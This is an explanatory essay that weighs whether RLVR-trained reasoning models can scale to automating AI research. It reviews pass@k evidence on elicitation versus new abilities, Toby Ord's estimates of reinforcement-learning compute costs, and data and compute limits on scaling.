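# Can AI systems that reason by chain of thought scale to automating AI research?

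## What is the argument that reasoning models will not automate AI research?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. OpenAI announced its first one, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading developers soon had their own. The possible use of these models that draws the most attention is AI research itself. A system that can do this research can help build a better system, which can then do more of it. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

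The argument that reasoning models will not automate AI research draws mainly on three analysts, who point to different limits of the method used to train these models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and training on the forum LessWrong, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, focus on how much additional training and computing power can achieve. Only Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist, directly disputes that such training will soon automate AI research. Each limit matters only if it is real and takes effect soon enough, since a shortage that begins in 2030 would not prevent automation in 2028.

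### How developers train a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining. A program runs a very large body of text through the model in tokens, each a short word or a piece of one. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Slowdown After 2028* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. The result of pretraining is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text, including a worked solution, but solves hard problems unreliably.

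A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. It helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer trace means more computation on the problem. The trace also records intermediate results that later steps can use. Users of older models could get a short trace by telling the model to work step by step, but models like the original GPT-4 made poor use of the extra tokens, according to *The promise of reasoning models*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

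Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made long reasoning traces useful. In the training loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a coding task with tests, and writes several attempts. The program scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. These scores are less noisy than human ratings. Correct attempts may be rare, though, and if every attempt at a problem fails, the loop has no success to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats finding correct attempts as the method's main difficulty.

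Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, then introduced reinforcement learning on chains of thought in 2024.

The change also moved some of the cost from training to inference. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for inference compute, the computation used to run the trained model, with every answer. Toby Ord (2025) estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning added something like 1% to the cost of training the first round of reasoning models. But most of the improvement came from reasoning traces about 30 times as long, which make every answer about 30 times as expensive.

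OpenAI's charts for o1 show performance climbing in a nearly straight line as compute goes up, both for training and for inference. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the amount by a constant factor. A straight line on such a chart has the form

score = a + b · log₁₀(compute),

which means that every further gain of b points takes ten times as much compute as the gain before it. On the inference chart, Ord reads a rise from about 20% to about 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, for a hundredfold increase. That is 30 points for each factor of ten. If an answer costs $1 at the 20% level, it costs $10 at 50% and $100 at 80%. The first 30 points cost an extra $9 and the next 30 an extra $90.

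Logarithmic returns diminish strongly but never reach zero. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of notes, Nesov applies this to the field as a whole. He argues that capability grows with the logarithm of resources, and that it has risen at a roughly steady pace because resources have grown exponentially. If resource growth slows, he expects progress to continue at a slower pace.

### What there is to automate

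"AI research" covers different kinds of work, which Toner and colleagues divide by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, build datasets and keep experiments running. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, decide which ideas get computing power, and interpret unexpected results. Toner and colleagues also rank the work by increasing difficulty, from engineering to conducting experiments, then generating ideas, and finally strategy and leadership.

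An older study, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), gives some idea of where researchers expected machines to struggle. Eight AI researchers and engineers described their working days and said which parts looked easy to automate. The table combines the two sources, and its last column gives opinions from 2024, before reasoning models.

| Part of the work | Examples | Usual job | View of Owen's interviewees in 2024 |
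| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Writing and debugging code, making training cheaper | Engineer | Easier for prototypes and debugging, unclear for performance work |
| Running experiments | Launching runs, watching for crashes | Engineer | Easier for monitoring, unclear for organizing large distributed runs |
| Choosing experiments | Adapting ideas, detailed plans | Scientist | Unclear |
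| Setting direction | Research agenda, conceptual thinking | Scientist | Harder |
| Judging results | Deciding whether a result confirms the hypothesis, finding causes | Both | Harder |

Owen found that high-level planning, one of the parts of the job that looked hardest, takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity. An AI system could therefore take over most of the working hours in a laboratory and still leave people with the decisions that the results depend on. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work much more finely, into over sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement). It describes these ratings as quite subjective and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

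Automation is partial when AI systems do some of these tasks, or large parts of them, and people do the rest. It is full when the research needs no human contribution. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reported that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. So partial automation is already here, and it seems to be having an effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own research work.

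The share of work left for people limits how much partial automation can speed up research. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at the old speed, research can go at most five times as fast, even if machines finish the rest instantly. A sceptic therefore only has to argue that reasoning models will remain unable to do some necessary part of research.

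### The premises, and who holds them

Nobody among these authors makes the whole argument. Put together from their separate pieces, it has six premises.

1. RLVR mostly elicits what the base model can already do. Elicitation means making a model use an ability it has more reliably, as opposed to giving it a new one. If RLVR does only that, pretraining sets the ceiling. Nesov raised this as a possibility in spring 2025, partly because base models had overtaken their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, once k was large.

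2. The cheap scaling of RLVR ends when it costs as much as pretraining. While reinforcement learning makes up 1% of the training bill, ten times as much of it raises the total by about 9%. Once it equals pretraining, the same tenfold step multiplies the total by 5.5, and later steps come close to the full factor of ten. This is Ord's premise. In October 2025 he thought that the leading companies were probably not far from that point, and that the gains from each step were too small to justify going much beyond it.

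3. Longer reasoning at run time cannot replace better training. This too comes from Ord, who argues that a longer trace gives a model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent. The user also pays for the extra time again with each problem.

4. Text runs out, and sooner for mixture-of-experts models. In a model of this design each token passes through only a small part of the parameters, which saves computation. But the compute-optimal way to train such a model, the one that gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed budget, uses several times more text per active parameter than an ordinary model needs. Nesov concludes that natural text will run short around the end of this decade.

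5. Training compute grows more slowly from about 2028 to 2030. Nesov holds that companies cannot go on more than doubling what they spend on their largest training systems each year unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper.

6. Skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to research. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that today's training builds in one prepared skill after another, whereas real jobs demand skills that people pick up as they go.

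Patel supports the sixth premise by noting that AI companies pay a whole supply chain of firms to build environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He reasons that this practice would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they aren't, human-level AI isn't close. He recalls a dinner where a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel agrees that one could, but says human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small judgment their work involves in each laboratory.

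Patel finds it very implausible that companies could use training on checkable tasks just to build an automated AI researcher, then have copies of it work out how machines should learn from experience. Such a system would have to succeed at a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, without the basic capacity to learn that children have. He adds that a company close to automating AI research would have no need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

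Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 for a different reason. He grants that AI may eventually do all the research that people understand well enough to specify as tasks. But he expects people to remain the bottleneck in the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. His claim is about how research is organized, so it could hold even if models learned much better than Patel thinks.

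The first three premises concern what developers can get from a given base model by training it further or running it for longer. The fourth and fifth concern how much better base models can become. A sceptic who relies on limits to scaling needs at least one premise from each group, since a strong enough base model might not need much reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning that created new abilities might make up for a weak base model. Premise 6 alone could rule out full automation.

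Ord and Nesov also disagree about pretraining. Ord writes that it had already stalled when reinforcement learning took over, whereas Nesov expects pretraining compute to grow rapidly until about 2028. Ord also doesn't rely on premise 1. He grants that reinforcement learning in general has gone past human level and beyond its training data, but objects to how much compute it takes. His essay is about what more compute can achieve, not about automated research. Patel quotes Ord's estimate with approval and complains that there is no well-fitted public trend for RLVR comparable to the one for pretraining. Yet he expects AI that can do essentially all knowledge work within a decade or two.

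Nesov's argument is conditional. He says progress might take decades if RLVR fails to create new abilities that are general enough, and if pretraining with the compute of about 2030 also falls short of the crucial thresholds, even with the easy improvements in scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory). He also makes the funding slowdown conditional on AI not having become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. In the discussion under the post, he said he did not particularly expect this scenario but wrote it up because he could not confidently rule it out. In his notes, he recommends treating most ideas of this kind as exploratory engineering, which works out what would follow from given assumptions, and not as forecasts.

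Nesov has since revised his view of premise 1. Relatively small models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad persuaded him that RLVR does more than elicit capabilities a model already has. As a baseline, he expects language models to automate the routine parts of AI research and eventually build their own successors without human help, because the engineering involved consists of checkable tasks that RLVR can train them to do. He doubts that this alone would set off a rapid acceleration, because crucial parts of such a system's learning would happen only between model releases, and each release takes a long time to make.

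## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

The first premise is that RLVR mostly elicits what the base model can already do. The argument for it starts from the fact that RLVR can only reinforce answers the model writes. How much this limits the model depends on the details of the update and on what counts as an existing ability.

### One training step

Most open work on RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how it applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first showing the model any reasoning written by people. One step of the training goes like this:

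1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program checks every answer and scores it 1 or 0.
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A cap keeps any single update small, and a penalty holds the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

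Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success gets a much stronger push than a common one. If none is correct, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for keeping to a required format, so a group of failures could still teach layout.)

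"Never solves" here means "never in 16 tries". A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in about 15% of groups of 16. If the success rate is 0.01%, about one group in 625 contains a success. The training signal therefore weakens gradually as problems get harder, and a developer who runs more attempts per problem can train the model on harder ones.

Over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, with one try per problem. Its reasoning traces grew longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches. The single-try score could rise either because the model learned to solve problems that were beyond it or because it became reliable at problems it had previously solved only occasionally.

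### Giving the base model more tries

Pass@k was meant to help, because it gives the base model many chances to show what it can do. Drawing exactly k answers per problem and noting whether any is correct would give a noisy result. Researchers instead draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-answer selections that contain only wrong answers. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of those contain no correct answer. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

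Training can make a model much better than its base model on pass@1 and much worse at large k. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per try of solving each problem in a test, and training turns it into a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 50% at every k. The base model scores 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 1% with one try, 10% with ten, 50% with 69 and 92% with 256. The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model solves almost twice as many problems when it gets 256 tries at each.

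Getting a correct answer at least once in many attempts may not be very useful because, as Nesov points out, outside a test there is often no way to tell which answer is correct.

### The evidence for elicitation

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison across many models. They tested base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B against RLVR-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with pictures, usually starting from models that already had some instruction training. The trained models did better when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. According to Nesov in *Slowdown After 2028*, this happened at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark.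 On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Nearly all the problems that the trained models solved were ones their starting models could also solve. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

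Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. The table gives its scores in percent on two test sets, Omni-MATH (competition problems) and MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
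| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The pattern is clear on Omni-MATH, where single-try accuracy rises while coverage falls. It is weaker on MATH500. After 150 training steps, the trained model still solved more problems than the base model at 256 attempts, and so did the models that Yue and colleagues trained with five other algorithms. The leads are at most six problems out of 500, but they don't fit the claim that base models consistently do better when given many attempts.

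Pass@k at large k can reveal new abilities when a model learns them from another model. Yue and colleagues tested a small model that had been distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on traces that R1 had written. Its pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k.

A different kind of experiment also seemed to support the elicitation view. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a trace for each. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to predict those traces token by token, without reinforcement learning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. It reached 56.7% when the software blocked the model from ending its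 trace and added "Wait".

About 54% of the 1,000 traces led to a correct answer, and training on the full pool brought no substantial further gain. The model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from so few traces, almost half of them wrong, and more likely learned to work at length and check its work. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained model.

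But s1 doesn't show that elicitation is all that reasoning training can do. Its training traces came from another reasoning model, and Yue and colleagues found that this kind of distillation can give a model new abilities. The result also left a lot of room for improvement. A model of the same size trained on 800,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6%, and R1 scored 79.8%.

### Is the crossing point a ceiling?

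Nesov drew a stronger conclusion from the crossing points. On a given benchmark, they barely moved between variants of GRPO or between 150 and 450 training steps, and if anything they moved toward fewer attempts. He suggested that the base model's score at its crossing point with a weakly trained model might be an upper bound on what a much more heavily trained model could achieve. Such a bound would severely limit this kind of training, because base models still fail many important tasks even with 400 attempts.

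This ceiling is an extrapolation from the results of particular training runs, and the mathematics of pass@k does not impose it. In the example above, the curves meet at 69 attempts and a score of 50%. If further training raised the share of problems that the model always solves to 60%, they would meet at about 91 attempts and a score of 60%.

Those runs also appear to have repeated their training problems unusually often. The run in the table used 2,000 problems in batches of 128, so if each step used one batch, the model went through the set about 29 times in 450 steps. DeepSeek's much longer run went through its questions 1.6 times. A model trained repeatedly on the same small set may give less varied answers for reasons that have little to do with the limits of RLVR.

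ProRL, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, tried to train for much longer without this loss. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It used a modified GRPO that filtered the training questions, penalized drift from a reference copy of the model, and periodically replaced that copy so that the model could keep changing. ProRL reports that prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

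Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested ProRL with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Four of ProRL's developers took part. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts compared. But over all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved only 48 that its starting model never solved, and it failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Every other trained model in the study also lost more questions than it gained, though the losses were small for the two 14-billion-parameter models (23 each, against gains of 8 and 16).

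RLVR can add abilities that the starting model lacks, but in these experiments it usually lost more abilities than it gained. It was still useful for making models more reliable on problems they could already solve. On one hard graph-coloring task, both ProRL and its starting model could solve every problem given 2,048 attempts, but on a single attempt ProRL solved 96% of them and the starting model 12%.

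Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time and can't check its work along the way, it will complete the task about once in ten billion tries. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it on about 90% of tries, even though it has no skill that the base model lacks. A ceiling measured on short competition problems is therefore little evidence of a ceiling on long tasks, where making existing skills more reliable can produce new results.

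### Correct answers from bad reasoning

Another problem with large k is that the base model may be guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at each problem would hit the correct answer at least once on about 64% of them.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version other researchers had trained with RLVR. A smaller reasoning model judged each trace several times, and the team checked some of its judgments by hand. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as it had in Yue and colleagues' study, but on the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts.

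Wen and colleagues also explain how GRPO could improve reasoning that it never inspects. Let p be the share of the model's traces that are sound, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the correct answer, and β the same chance for an unsound trace. With large groups, the average advantage of a sound trace is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If 20% of traces are sound, and sound traces succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%, the average advantage is +1.46 for sound traces and −0.36 for unsound ones. The update favors good reasoning just because good reasoning succeeds more often.

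This is a decent argument that RLVR does more than improve final answers. It doesn't show that the reasoning is new, since elicitation would also make sound traces more common. The experiment covers a single pair of models, and the trained one showed little advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva. Yue and colleagues had also anticipated the objection. They read the base model's correct attempts at the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The base models also caught up on programming benchmarks, where passing every test by luck is close to impossible. Guessing probably explains much of the reversal on AIME, but it can't explain all of it.

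### When training goes beyond the base model

People who expect RLVR to create new abilities often point to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, which started from random play and became stronger than any human. Nesov suggested in 2025 that RLVR might do the same with more compute, but noted that nobody had publicly shown it.

Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models differ from Go programs. First, there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so without pretraining, a language model would almost never produce a correct answer and earn a reward. Second, pretraining narrows the search, because text far from what the model has learned to write is mostly nonsense, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. Self-play also gives a Go program an opponent that is always about as strong as itself, so it always has some wins to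 learn from. With a fixed set of mathematics problems, a model may have no correct answers to learn from.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of abilities during RLVR mainly to problems that the base model solves only rarely. In a finite sample of attempts, the correct approach may not appear, and training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it does. On this account, RLVR destroys some abilities because developers sample too few attempts on the problems where more attempts would help.

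The clearest evidence of gains comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). It tracks individual problems through ordinary RLVR and finds that some problems the base model could not solve in 256 attempts become solvable. Meanwhile, other problems become unsolvable, and these losses increasingly cancel the gains, so the gains don't show in the total. Restricting updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while restricting updates to problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256.

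GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so that improvement must have come either from later attempts that succeeded or from an update rule that also learns from failures. Eight failures don't mean that a problem is impossible, since a model with a 1% success rate on it fails eight times in a row 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems which most require new reasoning provide no successes to reinforce, and proposes a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, to overcome this.

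The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model has learned beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished base model and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. When the same model first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable at what it could already do. Thirty-two attempts is few for this debate, however, and the base model might still overtake the trained one if both were given more. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) takes the opposing view, stating in its subtitle that "every pass@1 gain has a pass@k price".

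The effect of reinforcement learning probably also depends on what the model has to learn. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made correct answers much easier to draw out, but that the trained model's lead over the base model shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. This is expected, because practice at reasoning can't teach a model a fact it has never seen. A model can, however, build a new proof by combining steps it already knows.

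*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 review, describes an emerging consensus that RLVR sharpens the model's choices where it already succeeds and may produce new behavior near the edge of its competence. That seems about right, but whether the behavior counts as new depends partly on the definition. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model ordinarily gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense training never adds anything. But it can make an answer much more likely, for example by reducing the tries needed to reach it from a billion to ten.

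The evidence supports a weak form of the claim that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depends on the base model for its first successes, and the common recipes often reduce the range of problems a model can solve. The stronger claim, that the base model's score at a few hundred attempts is a permanent limit, has not held up. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, trained on budgets far below those of the leading companies.

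### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The leading companies' models have since produced results that no benchmark of this kind could measure. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

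On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might combine, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Earlier, when Anthropic first set Claude to work on the hypothesis, the model could not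 resolve it but found a related new result.

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before Claude did, so Claude can't have recalled a proof from its training text. If base models do limit what reasoning models can achieve in mathematics, the limit is high enough to allow the solution of a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. The possibility of such a limit is therefore a poor reason to expect progress to stop soon in a field where a computer can check the result. Whether such skill carries over to research without a reliable checker is a separate question.

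We can't tell from the proof how much of the ability came from RLVR, because the proof also depended on a stronger base model than those in the published experiments, on Alpöge's guidance, and on a checker that could reject faulty steps. Someone who holds the elicitation view could argue that the base model already had some small chance of finding each step, and that training only made it reliable enough to put millions of them together. Testing this would require pass@k curves for these models before and after reinforcement learning, on problems short enough that the base model might solve them, but neither company has published any.

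## How much improvement does more reinforcement learning buy?

Even if reinforcement learning (RL) can add abilities, developers may soon be unable to afford much more of it. In October 2025, Ord estimated the cost from a handful of charts that OpenAI had made public, because the leading companies keep most of their training curves secret.

### From two charts to a factor of a million

Ord started from OpenAI's two o1 charts, which show AIME scores rising with RL compute and with inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis spans about a factor of 100. Over that range, more inference raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raises it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times more inference compute but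 10,000 times more RL compute.

A chart from the launch of o3 supports this. It shows RL compute growing 10,000-fold across the training of o1 and then o3, while the score on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, compared with 30 for each tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord also compared whole models. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, so by his rule o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match it (the square root of ten is 3.2). OpenAI's charts roughly match this prediction. On a programming benchmark and a science benchmark, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. This fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI has not confirmed that.

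The last step converts RL into pretraining. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord takes an exchange rate from earlier work by Andy Jones and by Epoch AI, in which 100 times more training is worth about as much as 1,000 times more inference. Three factors of ten in inference correspond to six in RL, so

100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × RL.

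By this estimate, a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute if it came from RL alone.

### When the cheap phase ends

Ord estimates that developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold by October 2025, while at most doubling their training costs. This was possible because they started from almost no RL. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and raises RL compute tenfold in each row.

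| RL compute | Total training compute | Total compared with the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each additional step of reinforcement learning gives about the same gain, roughly equal to tripling the length of every reasoning trace. The first step took little compute for that gain, but the last takes almost ten times as much compute as all the training before it.

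xAI seems to have reached the third row in July 2025. Its launch video for Grok 4 included a chart showing about as much RL compute as pretraining compute. xAI had trained the model on 200,000 chips in one data center. Ord calculates that scaling its training another millionfold would require replacing each of those chips with five data centers of the same size, and the run would use five years of the world's electricity production. He thought the other leading developers might have one more cheap tenfold step left.

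A company may have reason to keep scaling RL even after it uses as much compute as pretraining. If each has used 1 unit, the next tenfold increase in RL adds 9 units, and on Ord's rule it saves the company from tripling its inference compute. If the company now uses D units to run the model, the saving is 2D, which exceeds the added training compute once D is above 4.5, a little over twice the 2 units already used for training. Ord says that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so one more tenfold increase could make sense. The one after that would need D to be above 45.

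In May 2025, before the Grok 4 chart appeared, Epoch AI already expected this convergence. o3 came out four months after o1 with ten times the compute for reasoning training, while the largest training runs were growing only about fourfold a year. RL is part of total training compute, so it can't outgrow the total for long. Epoch AI put DeepSeek-R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest training runs at more than 10²⁶. At those levels, RL compute growing tenfold every four months would catch up with the largest runs in about 11 months. Its growth would then have to slow from a thousandfold a year to fourfold. If each tenfold increase adds 15 AIME points, the yearly gain would fall from 45 points to 9.

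The forecast seems to have been about right for xAI, but its inputs were poor. Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by RL alone. These estimates differ by a factor of five, even though the two models are closely related and DeepSeek is the most open of the leading developers. At the forecast's growth rates, however, a factor of five moves the date by only about three and a half months.

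### One bit per attempt

Ord gives a separate explanation, published with Oxford AIGI, of why RL should be so inefficient. In pretraining, the model learns after every token what the correct token was. A choice among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits of information. A partly trained model can predict most tokens fairly well, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model gets at most 1 bit per trace, because it learns only at the end whether the whole trace succeeded.

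Pretraining on 10,000 tokens gives a model about 30,000 bits of information, while RL on a trace of the same length gives it at most 1 bit, which records whether the attempt succeeded. For a software task that takes a million tokens, the comparison is about 3 million bits to 1. RL provides the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, the average result carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% it carries 0.08.

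These figures limit how much a model could learn, and Ord notes that they don't measure how much it does learn. A checker that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit per answer. Some bits are also far more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution works is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is not. In DeepSeek's run, a small amount of information about correctness was enough to raise the model's AIME score by 62 points. The run scored 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, so the correctness scores contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

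Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the range of skills RL can teach a model, but not how good the model can get at each one. Pretraining taught models about fashion and Ming dynasty politics without their developers aiming for either. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. If RL on language models works like this, each new skill will need its own training, and developers will get fewer abilities they didn't aim for.

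Developers are also looking for ways around the one-bit limit. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the coding company Cursor describes attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a single bad step barely affects the final score. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's next-token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This gives the model a signal for every token in that part of the attempt, much as in pretraining.

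### How firm is the millionfold figure?

Ord's estimate of a million is 10 raised to the power of 3 × 2, where the 3 is the number of factors of ten in the exchange rate between training and inference and the 2 comes from the slopes. Small errors in either number therefore have large effects. On the o1 chart, the rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per factor of ten, slightly more than half the inference slope. Using that figure without rounding lowers the estimate from a million to about 285,000. If 100 times more training were worth only 100 times more inference, instead of 1,000 times, the estimate would be 10,000.

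Both inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord reads the slopes from a few points on axes without numbers, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. It recommends taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt". OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small share of the cost, so the early slopes may be worse than what a careful developer could achieve. Jones measured the exchange rate on programs that played the board game Hex, and language models may follow a different one. Most of the direct evidence on RL comes from a single mathematics competition.

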